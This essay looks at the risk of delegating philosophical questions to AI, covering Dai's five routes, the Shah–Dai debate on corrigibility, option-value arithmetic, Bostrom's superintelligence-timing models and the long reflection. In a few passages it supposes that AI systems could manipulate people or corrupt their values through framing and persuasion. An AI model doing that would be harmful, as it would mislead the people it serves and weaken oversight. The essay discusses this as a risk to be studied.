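# Keeping Philosophical Questions Open as a Safeguard Against Errors Delegated to AI

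## What delegated philosophical error is and why it may be permanent

Delegated philosophical error is a mistaken answer to a philosophical question that people adopt or act on because they left the question to an AI system. Such questions include what has value, how much future people count compared with present ones, and which beings have minds that matter. People have always made mistakes about these questions, but with AI, a single mistaken answer could guide many decisions before anyone has found a way to check it.

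Suppose a government has to regulate digital minds, meaning computer programs that might have experiences. Its officials ask an AI system whether such programs can suffer, and the system answers that they cannot. Parliament writes the answer into property law, courts dismiss suits on the programs' behalf, and companies build an industry that runs billions of copies. If the answer is wrong, the industry causes suffering on an enormous scale and nobody has legal standing to complain. If the government instead wrongly decides that the programs do suffer, it might give them votes and income. Things that feel nothing would then hold political power, and the government would have trouble taking the votes back.

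This story could happen with an obedient machine, since the officials wanted an honest answer and the system gave them its best one. Much AI safety research aims at systems that do what their users want, or at corrigible systems, which accept correction, retraining or shutdown by those responsible for them. Both properties help when the overseers can recognise that something has gone wrong, but they don't give the overseers knowledge they lack.

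The gap showed up early in work on inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a machine infers what people want from what they do. In *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process*, Armstrong (2016) objected that such a machine would have to do moral philosophy as a human would, and do it well, in situations nobody can yet imagine. One commenter pointed out that observing behaviour may never reveal what someone wants, because a person who likes apples and a person who irrationally acts as if they do will behave the same way. Another, the computer engineer Wei Dai, noted that the person at the centre of the system may not know their own values or how to find them out, or may be confidently wrong about them.

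A philosophical answer can be mistaken because it gets a fact wrong or because people would reject it on reflection. The word "suffering", for example, developed to describe people and animals, and past usage may not settle whether it applies to a program. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026), allows that there may be no objectively correct way to extend a concept to such cases, but adds that people can still care a great deal that the extension be one they would endorse. In the comments on Dai's essay *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023), one reader doubted that there is any right way to do philosophy, and another replied that this makes delegation harder to defend. If there is no correct method for a machine to discover, people have to decide which methods they endorse before they hand the work over.

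### Dai's five routes

The general worry has its best-known statement in a short post by Dai (2019), *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*. A good long-term future, Dai argues, appears to depend on getting many philosophical questions right that humans find hard. Dai at first saw only three ways for AI to turn out well in this respect, and later added two that other people had suggested:

1. People solve all the important philosophical problems in advance and program the solutions into the AI.
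2. People solve metaphilosophy and program that into the AI, which then solves the problems on its own.
3. The AI learns philosophical reasoning from humans, or uses simulations of humans to do the reasoning.
4. Everyone agrees to stop technological progress some time after AI arrives but before space colonisation, and humans, perhaps with AI help, spend thousands or millions of years on the problems. This is the "long reflection".
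5. Developers make AI systems corrigible to their users. Some users care about getting philosophy right, and their systems keep them safe, and secure them a fair share of the universe, until they do.

Metaphilosophy is the study of what philosophical reasoning is and what makes it succeed or fail. Williamson (2025), in *Reflecting on One's Own Philosophical Practice*, defines it as philosophical reflection on philosophy itself, which makes it part of philosophy. It therefore shares philosophy's difficulties, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to solve it first. Dai's standard for a solution is also hard to meet, because people would have to understand philosophical reasoning as well as they now understand mathematical reasoning. In June 2026, the research group Forethought interviewed Dai on whether people must solve metaphilosophy before they can trust AI with crucial questions about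 the long-run future, which was still unsettled.

The routes require very different amounts of openness. Solving every philosophical question in advance requires none once the AI is running, but it means finishing, on a deadline, work that has occupied philosophers for millennia. Programming in a metaphilosophy, or training an AI on human reasoning, lets the answers come later but fixes the method at the start, and a flaw in the method will carry over into the answers it produces.

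*Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (Dai, 2019) gives a reason to expect flaws in the trained version. Philosophers propose ideas and evaluate them, and doing so changes an inner state that affects how they propose and evaluate ideas next time. Machine learning might copy how they evaluate ideas, but it has little data on how they propose them and none on the inner state, which cannot be observed.

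The long reflection and the corrigible-AI route both depend on philosophical questions staying open throughout. Halting for a long reflection achieves nothing if someone has already fixed the values that will govern the future. The corrigible-AI route explicitly requires that missing philosophical knowledge "doesn't cause disaster in the meantime".

Dai concludes that competition, poor coordination and human weaknesses make it hard to follow any of the five routes without something going wrong. One commenter, Shmi, called this an argument from lack of imagination, since nobody had proved the list complete. Dai answered that when people work on a problem for some time and every approach they find looks hard, that is evidence the problem is hard. Another commenter, William_S, asked whether so much philosophy is needed for a pretty good future, or only for an optimal one. Dai granted a significant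 chance that "we could just get lucky" and that enough philosophy for a pretty good future is easy. William_S read the argument as a case for putting more effort into philosophy because large amounts of value are at risk, not as proof that things are hopeless without it. That reading seems about right, since the post lists known routes and obstacles without assigning a probability to any of them.

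### Whether corrigible AI is enough

The corrigible route requires the least of people in advance, which may be why it drew the longest debate. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, commented under the post that this approach might "just work", because if researchers solve alignment and enough overseers care about the philosophical questions, the overseers will get them answered. Dai replied that the plan also needs a defence against value corruption, meaning a change in someone's values that is caused by manipulation or bad argument and that the person would reject if they understood how it happened.

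Some corruption is deliberate, as when a company uses its AI to persuade people of views that profit the company. Shah saw this as an incentive problem, and so mostly a matter for policy. Shah and Dai disagreed more about accidental corruption. Shah expected that cautious overseers would tell the AI they worried about their values drifting, and that a corrigible system would then take care not to cause such drift. Dai doubted that the cautious overseers would be in charge. AI companies compete for customers, so their systems will have to cater to end users, who may not be cautious. If the systems answer to the companies instead, the companies hold tremendous power, which corrupts in its own way. Shah agreed that this last point was a problem, and hoped that most power would stay with overseers while broader governance kept users from seriously harming everyone else.

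Another worry, raised by Dai, is that a corrigible AI's questions could corrupt the person who answers them. In a fast-moving world, such a system will be unsure about a great deal and will have to keep asking. Suppose the system in the digital-minds case needs to know whether the officials regard deleting a copy as a death. It has to describe the deletion somehow, and it can compare it to closing a file or to killing an animal. Officials who answer several hundred such questions may end up with a view they got from the comparisons. Dai saw no good solution within the corrigible approach that avoided solving hard philosophical problems.

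Shah answered first that the same thought would presumably corrupt the officials if it occurred to them unprompted, so the problem does not come from AI. His second answer was that the overseers could work out a theory of value corruption with the AI's help, while the AI held back the risky queries until the theory was ready. This second answer is a good one if there is enough time to develop the theory. But an AI that holds back its questions has to stall or guess in the meantime, and Dai's premise was that the world would be moving too fast for it to stall.

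By this point the disagreement had narrowed to whether a corrigible AI could help much with philosophy. Dai thought it might not if humans had made little progress on metaphilosophy by the time it arrived, and expected developers to spend more on technical ability because the market pays for it. Any corruption that set in before a better design took over would probably remain. Shah expected AI systems to end up with roughly the human mix of abilities, because developers were producing them in roughly the way humans were produced, and noted that there is plenty of philosophical writing to train on. Dai replied that nobody knows why humans developed philosophical ability, so although AI might develop it for the same unknown reason, counting on that is risky. Shah called this a strong argument for Dai's position but remained optimistic, despite having already cut the optimistic line from the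 newsletter for lack of good arguments.

Developments since then have somewhat supported Shah's view of AI's raw ability. An interview that Robert Wiblin recorded in February 2026 covered how useful the philosopher William MacAskill finds ChatGPT for analytic philosophy. There has been less progress on Dai's other question to Shah, which was how anyone would know that an AI that appears to be helping with philosophy is not pushing people "off the rails".

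### No agreed test

In mathematics, a person or an AI system can write a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Readers still have to check that the statement being proved is the one they care about, but if it is and the proof passes, they do not have to trust whoever wrote it.

The officials in the digital-minds case have no such check. A proof settles a debate in mathematics, but Dai writes in *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* that perhaps no fixed number of rounds of argument is enough in philosophy. Dai compares philosophy to an idealised computer, described by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, that can edit what it has already printed. It counts as having solved a problem if it makes only finitely many edits and the final output is correct. Someone watching could know that the machine will eventually reach the right answer without knowing whether its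 current answer is right. The government is in the same position when it legislates based on the answer available at the time.

People who are hopeful about AI philosophy mostly accept this. In *Can AI do philosophy?* (2026), the blogger Bentham's Bulldog argues that AI could do philosophy well but still calls its answers "generally unverifiable". AI Impacts' *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom* attributes this to a lack of clear definitions, without which there are no guidelines for judging whether an attempt at philosophy succeeded.

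The essay *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* (2026) lays out the dissenting view that philosophy is a science with methods not starkly different from those of other sciences, so an AI that can automate the others should be able to automate philosophy too. Its author, however, thinks Dai is more likely to be right. A commenter on the essay asked why, if philosophy is so ordinary, it has nothing even remotely like the formal models of mathematics and science, though these are far from perfect. Mathematics has logic and set theory, and science has Solomonoff induction, a mathematical recipe for predicting data that gives more weight to simpler hypotheses.

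Agreement might serve as a substitute test. A commenter under *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* suggested building better and better models of philosophical reasoning, comparing them with one another and with human reasoning kept out of their training, and gaining confidence if they kept agreeing. Dai objected that the models could fail on entire classes of philosophical problems that nobody would test because nobody has yet realised they exist. Testing also gets harder as the AI becomes more capable. A 2026 Forethought podcast episode discussed whether people could tell that an AI was superhuman at philosophy, given how hard it is to evaluate work beyond one's own competence.

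### Which errors last

An undetected error need not be a disaster. Carlsmith points out that people get philosophical questions wrong all the time, from whether a hot dog is a sandwich to whether a fetus is a person, and life goes on. These mistakes can be quite harmful, but in his view they threaten the whole future only if they lead people "more permanently, down the wrong path".

Dai has made a similar distinction between bad philosophy and bad economic policy. A critic asked why bad philosophy should worry anyone more than economic policies that look good but are bad, since both are hard to evaluate. Dai answered that people can probably recover from bad economic policy. Part of the reason is surely that bad economic policy hurts people who can say so. When a price control causes shortages, the voters who go without can throw the government out. But if a government wrongly rules that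 programs cannot suffer, the mistake causes voters no such hardship, and the programs cannot vote against it.

Losing the chance to recover is called lock-in, an event after which far fewer long-run outcomes remain likely. In value lock-in, the outcomes are the values held by those with power. Laws, machines, or a population that no longer wants to reconsider might bring it about. Value corruption is especially hard to reverse because it damages the standard that people would use to detect it. Shah ran into this problem when suggesting, as evidence for optimism, that philosophical progress over the past few centuries seems to have improved the world faster than new technology has led people's values astray. Shah added that if our ancestors' values had been corrupted, we would not see it as corruption.

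Dai's view of how much philosophy has to come before powerful AI has a serious rival. In the comments on Armstrong's post, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano disputed the idea that building AI would force people to lock in answers to a wide range of philosophical questions, which they must therefore resolve first. Christiano accepted that ignorance would cause losses along the way, for example in deciding how to trade haste against the risk of extinction, and that AI might speed up technology more than philosophy. But Christiano tentatively estimated that the total loss from philosophical error would be "modest over the next subjective century". A subjective century is a century of experience, which could fit into far fewer calendar years if minds come to run faster. Christiano held more firmly that metaphilosophy and the control of AI are separate problems, and that worries about the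 first should not hold up work on the second. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, agreed that the philosophy could come after AI, provided that the AI's values could take in the results of unforeseen philosophical progress.

Carlsmith reached much the same position ten years later, arguing that people need to take the next few steps well but do not need to know the whole path. He makes an exception for manipulation. Most of the advanced systems people work with, including those used for alignment research, will be in a position to manipulate them, and telling manipulation from honest persuasion in unfamiliar cases takes philosophical judgment. People therefore cannot wait for better AI to solve this problem.

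Christiano's view depends on philosophical questions staying open as much as Dai's does. Answers can come after AI only if nothing closes the questions in the meantime, so the two disagree mostly about how much damage to expect before the answers arrive. There are four main strategies for limiting that damage. People can reflect before making irreversible choices, for as long as they might still learn something that would change the decision. They can postpone fixing values, with rules that stop any person, state or AI system from settling them permanently. Developers can keep AI systems' philosophical views varied, so that the systems don't all make the same mistake. And people can keep their own views from converging on whatever AI says, so that someone might still notice when it is wrong.

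## When waiting is worth more than deciding

Economists use the concept of option value to measure the benefit of taking time to reflect before an irreversible choice. Option value is the extra worth of a choice that keeps later choices available when one may learn more before making them. The idea comes from environmental economics. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied when to develop land that nobody could later restore, and the economist Claude Henry published much the same idea that year.

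Suppose a government could build a dam in a wild valley, and consider two periods with illustrative numbers. In the second period, the dam will be worth 6 and the wild valley will be worth either 10 or nothing, with equal chances. The government will know which by the start of that period. The valley is worth 5 on average, so a government that goes by the average builds the dam at once. A government that waits will keep the valley if it is worth 10 and build the dam if it is worth nothing, for an average of 8. Waiting adds 2, so the government should build at once only if the dam is worth over 2 more than the valley in the first period.

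Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the general form. Option value is the expected value of the best choice after learning, minus the value of the choice that looks best beforehand:

E[max(dam, valley)] − max(E[dam], E[valley])

The OECD defines quasi-option value as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It can never be negative, since a government that learns something can always ignore it and do what it would have done anyway. Some economists add "quasi" because an older concept is also called option value and, unlike this one, depends on a dislike of risk.

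Fisher adds two conditions. Postponing a decision has value only if the people deciding will learn something by waiting, and the information has value only if they are still free to act on it. In Arrow and Fisher's model, information arrives with time whether or not anyone develops the land, which Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, calls "independent learning". Most philosophical learning requires someone to work on the question. If the officials in the digital-minds case put off their ruling for twenty years and nobody does that work, they will know little more than when they started.

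They also have to decide what counts as waiting. The OECD points out that both the costs of a policy and the benefits it gives up can be irreversible. If companies can run billions of copies while parliament thinks, and the programs do suffer, nobody can undo that suffering. A temporary limit on the number of copies would be easier to reverse, though the companies might never recover the money they lost. To keep the question open, the officials therefore have to pick the interim rule that would do the least permanent damage if it turned out to be mistaken, rather than do nothing.

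### A worked example

The valley is an easy case because the government learns the exact truth, nobody else can build the dam in the meantime, and waiting loses only the first period's use of it. The next example is harder in all these respects. Its numbers are also illustrative, not estimates.

Suppose people have to answer a philosophical question and then act on the answer irreversibly. Acting on the right answer is worth 1, and acting on a wrong one is worth 0. If they decide now, they are right with probability p = 0.4. If they wait and reflect, they are right with probability r = 0.7, but the delay costs a share c = 0.02 of the value. There is also a probability h that someone else decides badly while they are waiting, which leaves an expected value of only w = 0.1. Waiting is better when

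(1 − h) · r · (1 − c) + h · w > p

With these numbers, the left side is 0.686 − 0.586h, so waiting is better than deciding now as long as h is below about 49%. People can accept nearly even odds that a rival will spoil the outcome because reflection improves their own chances so much.

The value lost to delay affects the threshold for h less than one might expect. If the loss rises from 2% to 10%, the threshold falls only to about 43%. But if reflection raises the chance of being right to just 0.5 instead of 0.7, the threshold falls to 23%. Anyone who argues for waiting therefore needs a reason to think that people will learn a good deal, and the history of philosophy makes it hard to be confident that they will. How likely rivals are to act first depends on competition, which is a separate subject.

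### Options that nobody uses

So far the example assumes that whoever holds power at the end of the wait will use what people have learned. Let u be the probability that they do. If they don't, they decide as people would have decided at the start, and are right with probability p. This replaces r in the formula with

u · r + (1 − u) · p

At u = 0.5, the chance of a right answer after waiting falls from 0.7 to 0.55, and the threshold for h falls from 49% to about 32%. At u = 0.25, the threshold is about 18%. At u = 0, waiting is never worthwhile, because the delay does harm and people then do what they would have done anyway, whatever they learned in the meantime.

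*The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed* quotes a stronger version of this objection from Lukas Gloor, a researcher who works on reducing future suffering. Gloor was replying to the argument that even people who doubt that the future will be good should want to prevent human extinction, because later generations will know more and can still decide not to settle space. Some supporters hold that a credence of 1 to 20% in views that stress the good the future could contain is enough to make survival a top priority. Gloor thinks this reasoning gives option value far too much weight. Gloor writes that "option value doesn’t help in the cases where it is most needed", because if the future goes badly, the people or machines in charge will be indifferent or malicious and will make worse decisions than people today would.

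In the worked example, suppose there is an even chance that careful people are in charge after the wait, and that otherwise the people in charge are right only one time in ten. The chance of a right answer is then 0.4, the same as at the start. With the 2% loss from delay, waiting is worse than deciding immediately, even if no rival ever interferes.

Using an average value of u can also be misleading, because the rulers who ignore what people have learned may be the ones whose mistakes do the most harm. Suppose half of the possible futures have careful rulers and half have careless ones, and a wrong answer does ten times as much damage under the careless rulers. Waiting then helps only in the careful half, where less is at stake. Multiplying the average u by the average damage would overstate the benefit more than fivefold.

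Gloor was objecting to an argument about extinction, so the objection only partly applies here. People who postpone a ruling on digital minds by ten years can expect to be governed by institutions much like today's, and some of those people will still be in office. The objection gets stronger as the delay gets longer, because people who start a wait of thousands of years have almost no control over who will finish it. Organising such a wait so that its results get used is a problem for the long reflection.

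### What delay costs if all future people count

The 2% loss from delay in the example was arbitrary. In *Astronomical Waste*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) tried to estimate a real figure, the number of lives humanity loses for each year it puts off settling space. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has roughly 10¹³ stars. Bostrom assumes that an advanced civilisation could draw 10⁴² computer operations a second from each star, and that simulating a human mind takes about 10¹⁷ operations a second. The supercluster could then support 10³⁸ human lives a century, and each second of delay loses about 10²⁹ of them. Even if the future holds only biological humans, with ten billion around each star, the loss is more than ten trillion lives a second.

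Bostrom concluded that this argument favours caution, even though it seems to call for extreme haste. Galaxies last for billions of years, and any delay that people today could cause would last years or decades, so settling space a little late would lose only a tiny fraction of the total that extinction would lose. He estimated that cutting the risk of an existential catastrophe by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. (One per cent of a billion years is 10 million years.) An existential catastrophe here is one that wipes out intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently and drastically limits what it can become. The second kind could include an irreversible philosophical mistake.

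The expansion of space offers another way to estimate the loss from delay, because it permanently carries galaxies out of reach. The philosopher Toby Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, puts the relative loss at "about one part in five billion" a year. A rough calculation gives nearly the same figure. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, describes the part of the universe that people could still affect as a sphere with a radius of 16.5 billion light years. On a map that expands with space, a signal sent one year later reaches about one light year less far. Shortening the radius by one light year reduces the sphere's volume by about one part in 5.5 billion.

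At Ord's rate, a 10,000-year wait would shrink what humanity could reach by about 0.0002%. Losing the 2% in the worked example would take around 100 million years. Ord's figures assume the standard model of cosmology, in which the expansion of space keeps accelerating. Ord says this model is not settled, and that the limits would need a new analysis if something very different replaced it. But if the true loss were a hundred times greater, the loss over 10,000 years would still be only 0.02%.

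If c is that small, the threshold for h in the worked example moves from 49% to 50%, so lost galaxies barely affect whether someone who counts all future people should wait. The risk of extinction during the wait matters much more. If each year of reflection carried a one-in-a-million risk of extinction from war, disease or anything else, the risk over 10,000 years would be about 1%, some 5,000 times the loss from receding galaxies. A long wait therefore loses little only if people have first made the world very safe.

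*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) models this trade-off. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people across the full range of intellectual work.) Every year of delay adds some background risk, and launching a superintelligent system carries a one-off risk that shrinks as safety research continues. The best time to launch is when another year of research would raise the chance of a safe launch by no more, proportionally, than a year of background risk would lower the chance of surviving until launch. The model leaves out impatience and deaths from old age, but Binder was still surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. Selfish actors who care about their own survival should accept even more risk.

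### What delay costs if only present people count

All of this assumes that a life that never begins is a loss. On a person-affecting view, only the welfare of people who exist or will exist anyway matters, and extinction is bad because it cuts their lives short. Bostrom noted in *Astronomical Waste* that someone who holds this view should give much more weight to speed, since present people gain from advanced technology only if they live to see it.

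Bostrom (2026) turns that remark into a model in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He starts from the fact that about 170,000 people die every day, most from age-related and other medical causes that a well-aligned superintelligence might cure. He compares building one to risky heart surgery, which can be worth having because the patient will die without it. People now have about 40 years left on average. If medicine kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, they would have about 1,400. Someone who cares only about expected years of life should therefore prefer launching superintelligence today to never launching it, as long as the risk that it kills everyone is below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

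The choice between launching now and never launching is artificial, so Bostrom then asks how long to wait if safety research lowers the risk by a fixed proportion each year. Waiting makes the launch safer, but about one person in forty dies during each year of delay. The table gives the delay that maximises expected years of life.

| Yearly fall in risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
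|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | none | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The delays are mostly short, because fast-moving research is soon finished and people gain little by waiting for research that barely moves.

Bostrom's equations also imply a fixed level of risk at which to launch. Let m₀ be the yearly chance of dying before the launch (1/40), m₁ the chance after a successful one (1/1,400), and s the rate at which research reduces the risk. It is best to launch once the risk has fallen to

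(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + s)

If research cuts the risk by 10% a year, s is about 0.105, and the model's best policy is to launch once the chance of killing everyone falls to 18.6%, however high it was to begin with.

By the same equations, a year's delay near the best launch date is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk by about two percentage points, so a one-point reduction justifies a delay of roughly half a year. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), a one-point reduction justified a delay of more than 10 million years. The two papers have the same author and do not disagree about how dangerous AI is, and nearly all of the difference comes from whether future people count.

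Bostrom then makes the model more realistic, and some of its results change sharply. With an initial risk of 50% that falls by 1% a year, the best choice in the basic model is to launch at once. If people value each later year 3% less than the one before, the best delay becomes 29 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good as life now, it is again best to launch at once, and if people get less out of each extra year the longer they live, the best delay is 4.4 years. But when research halves the risk every year, the best delay stays between 3.2 and 3.9 years under the same changes.

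In a further version, safety research speeds up once a finished system exists, because researchers can test that system and use it in their work. The best plan is then often to reach that point quickly and pause for months or a few years before full release, which Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Giving priority to the worst off would shorten the delay further, since people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait. An anti-ageing treatment that arrived before superintelligence would lengthen the delay. Bostrom thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years if people were confident that age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years.

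*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a paper on pacing AI development, gives an exact condition for when to learn early or late. The condition favours learning later if stronger models make research more productive, and if early knowledge goes out of date as AI advances. Existing dangers favour learning first, because waiting leaves them unreduced. The paper is about safety research, but philosophical knowledge probably goes out of date more slowly. What researchers know about one AI system may not apply to the next, while a good argument about what suffering is should keep most of its value when a better model comes out. That removes one of the reasons for leaving the philosophy until after AI.

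### The replies to Bostrom

Most critics accepted the arithmetic but objected to its inputs. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, commented under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that ordinary people have preferences that a count of healthy years leaves out. They want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end, and some want to live in a world they understand. On this view, Bostrom gets the interests of present people wrong, even if nobody else matters. Bostrom answered that the paper does discuss concern for children, and that people who want their parents to live have a reason to hurry. He agreed that the wish for the world not to end needs an analysis of extinction risk, which the paper leaves for later.

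Another commenter tested how much such a wish would change. If people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations, and the initial risk is 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best delay rises from 8 months to 11 years. People would still expect to live 1,008 years instead of 1,120, and by the model's formula the risk at launch would be about 6% instead of 18.6%. In every case in Bostrom's basic table, the best delay would then be at least four years. This is probably the most useful reply, because it shows that the short delays depend on giving future people almost no weight.

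In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom's paper never mentions consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone risks an AI apocalypse, though he does not ask for unanimity, which would amount to a ban. He suspects that most people would not accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in exchange for a life of 1,000 years, which is a plausible guess about what a survey would find. Bostrom replied to a similar complaint in the comments that one can work out what a choice would do for people without saying who should make it. The paper states that its analysis does not, on its own, support any particular policy.

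A commenter called habryka went further and compared the person-affecting view to that of someone willing to kill anyone who stands in the way of their survival. If earlier generations had reasoned this way, habryka argued, they would have gambled everything on slim chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. Bostrom did not defend the view as correct, but thought it worth knowing what it would recommend, since it could be included in a "moral parliament", a way of handling moral uncertainty that gives each ethical theory some influence over the decision.

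The argument then moved to what people actually care about. Habryka pointed out that governments plan for nuclear waste over hundreds of years, and that nearly any politician would be horrified if everyone became infertile, even if everyone alive lived happily. Another commenter replied that birth rates are falling, that emissions keep rising after decades of debate, and that a survey by Schubert and colleagues found that people don't regard human extinction as uniquely bad when asked in the plainest way. Bostrom added that governments spend far more on the current population than on the distant future. This evidence suggests that most people care about future generations to some extent, but much less than *Astronomical Waste* would require, though it doesn't show how much they ought to care.

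### Who counts

Philosophers also have not settled how much weight to give people who do not yet exist. The total view, on which *Astronomical Waste* mainly relies, makes the people now alive almost negligible beside the trillions who might come later. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* rejects the use of that paper to justify delaying AI, and would judge AI with the same tools used for other policy questions. The person-affecting view also has an awkward result. In the comments on Bostrom's paper, one reader compared a 97% chance that everyone dies with a policy that certainly kills 97% of people and gives the rest very long lives. The simplest version of the model scores them equally, though in the second case the survivors could still have descendants. Bostrom replied that the simple model was not meant to show that such a risk is acceptable, and that people may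 have other reasons to treat a deliberate killing differently. But anyone who thinks the first case is worse because it could end human history already gives some weight to people who do not yet exist.

How much moral weight future people have is one of the philosophical questions that people might want to reflect on before doing anything irreversible, but they need at least a rough answer to decide how long to reflect. An AI system that advises a government on when to stop waiting also has to assume an answer. If it assumes that only present people count, it may recommend a delay of months and present this as a finding about medicine and risk, when the recommendation depends mostly on an ethical assumption.

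The deaths in Bostrom's model result from delaying medicine. People can often leave a philosophical question open without delaying any, and the difficulty is then smaller. A government could approve an AI-designed cancer drug before ruling on whether programs can suffer. One commenter on the paper objected that Bostrom offers a false choice between superintelligence and stagnation, since less autonomous, less general AI could also bring very ambitious benefits. Bostrom allows that specialised AI might produce an anti-ageing breakthrough, though he finds this more plausible if AGI is still decades away. The case is hard when the cure itself depends on the open question. If the fastest way to end ageing were to run a billion copies of a program that might be able to suffer, officials who put off their ruling would have to either delay the cure or risk causing suffering on an enormous scale.

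## The long reflection and its successors

The long reflection is the best-known plan for waiting on a grand scale. William MacAskill described it in interviews in 2018, which *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects. People would first cut the risk of extinction to almost zero, and perhaps deal with the worst present problems, such as poverty. They would then spend a very long time working out what is valuable, while committing to as little as possible. They would spread to other stars or remake civilisation on a large scale only afterwards. Ord keeps this order in *The Precipice*, and calls the first stage "existential security" and the last "achieving our potential".

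Proposed lengths for the long reflection vary widely. Ord wrote of centuries or more, the Global Priorities Institute in Oxford wrote of perhaps tens of thousands of years, and MacAskill spoke of 10,000 years in one interview and perhaps a million in another. MacAskill pictured ten billion people debating for 10,000 years and compared them to someone who thinks for a few minutes before choosing a career. If humanity lasts a billion years, 10,000 years is the same share of that time as seven hours is of an 80-year life.

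The longer versions need an extraordinarily safe world. A yearly extinction risk of one in a million matters little over 10,000 years but adds up to about 63% over a million years. For this reason, *What is existential security* defines the first stage by the total risk across all time.

MacAskill's early description sounded like a near-total halt to large projects. Ord's narrower rule would have people hold back from bold actions that might lock in much of the future's course, such as genetically improving human biology or letting people adopt very different bodies. They could go ahead once they were confident enough in the broad shape of their goal, even if the whole inquiry wasn't finished.

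MacAskill also ruled out telling an obedient AI to work out what is right and then do it, which he called "quite a reckless thing to do". He wanted AI systems to supply arguments, and perhaps new experiences that bear on moral questions, while people made the judgments. People might later hand over more of the judgments, but only gradually and perhaps over a very long time.

### A shorter reflection with AI

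In *For A Deep Reflection* (2026), Bentham's Bulldog reports that Ord never meant the long reflection as an exact proposal, and accepts that nobody could freeze progress for 1,000 years. But once AI can do intellectual work cheaply, a few years of reflection with its help might achieve more than people could in 1,000 years without it. Some people now call this a "deep reflection".

A short reflection would require far less sacrifice from the people who live through it. In *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, Stocker (2020) asked how anyone could expect 500 generations to give up their own interests for people more remote from them than the pyramid builders are from us. Stocker thought the best answer to this kind of objection was to complete the reflection quickly. By one estimate, everyone who has ever lived has performed about 10³⁶ mental operations in total, and a planet-sized computer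 could perform 10⁴² a second, enough to repeat all human thought so far in a millionth of a second. But people would have to build the computer first, and Stocker pointed out that they could make an irreversible mistake before they finished it.

How much time AI saves also depends on what people delegate to it. If they make the judgments themselves, as MacAskill wanted, they still need time to understand the arguments. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse, illustrates this with the example of explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BC. An argument that would change someone's mind after a million years of thought may not persuade them in an afternoon. The officials in the digital-minds case could save time by accepting the AI's conclusion on trust, but they would then be delegating the question, which the reflection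 was meant to avoid.

### Stopping irreversible acts

During a reflection of any length, someone has to keep everyone else from acting first. Stocker argues that breaking an agreement to wait could be rational. A group that expects huge rewards for the first settlers of the galaxy may launch early, much as the Allies had reason to develop nuclear weapons before the Axis powers could. Fear of a breach also makes one more likely, because the likelier it seems, the less anyone gains by waiting. In the worked example, waiting was worthwhile only if the chance that a rival would spoil the outcome stayed below 49%. Each party that gives up on the agreement raises that chance for the rest.

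The economist Robin Hanson (2021) thinks that enforcement would have to cover much more than rockets. In *Long reflection is crazy bad idea*, he points out that many small local choices push in the same direction and within a few decades add up to changes that would be extremely hard to reverse. Preventing a nuclear war or a pandemic takes coordination about a few exceptional events, but preventing ordinary social drift for centuries would take something so much stronger and more intrusive that it would deserve the name "world government". It would presumably also leave very few places where people could try living differently.

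The best reply is that the long reflection doesn't have to prevent most of this. In *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, an online discussion from 2021, one commenter suggested allowing changes that are extremely hard to reverse and firmly ruling out only those that are impossible to reverse even in principle. Ord also guesses that the only binding international rules needed would be the minimum required to stop people in one or two countries from endangering everyone's future.

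But as another commenter answered, almost nothing short of extinction is irreversible if one imagines enough effort to reverse it. A country that ran its economy on billions of digital minds could in principle shut the industry down, but might never manage to. A workable ban therefore has to name particular acts, even though it will then fail to prevent other lasting changes.

Some acts would be much easier to ban than others. A participant in the same discussion could not imagine governments funding Alzheimer's research while forbidding, for millennia, anything that kept people alive past 120. They thought it might be possible to delay technologies that are expensive and offer individuals no clear benefit. Settling other stars, the act that supporters of the long reflection most want to postpone, will probably fit that description for a long time.

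Stocker also doubts that humanity can become safe before it makes the big decisions. Ending the risk of nuclear war might require a global government, or one power with a monopoly on nuclear weapons, and people were supposed to reflect before making that sort of choice. MacAskill's suggestion that people with enhanced minds might do the reflecting has the same problem, because whether to enhance human minds is one of the questions the reflection is meant to answer.

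Ord accepts part of this. In *The Precipice*, he writes that the way to minimise lock-in overall is to lock in a small number of constraints, and suggests treating them like a constitution, which people can amend only with difficulty. This helps if the early choice was a treaty, but much less if it was to give one power all the nuclear weapons, because nobody could make that power obey an amendment.

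### Knowing when to stop

Whoever enforces the reflection must also let it end. Hanson expects people to get used to a static world of debate and come to see it as proper, even ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could veto every proposal to do so, and it might last forever. One reply in the online discussion was that people can evidently live that way, since human societies changed very slowly for most of history. That makes a long reflection look more bearable, but it also makes Hanson's fear more plausible, because comfortable people have little reason to end it.

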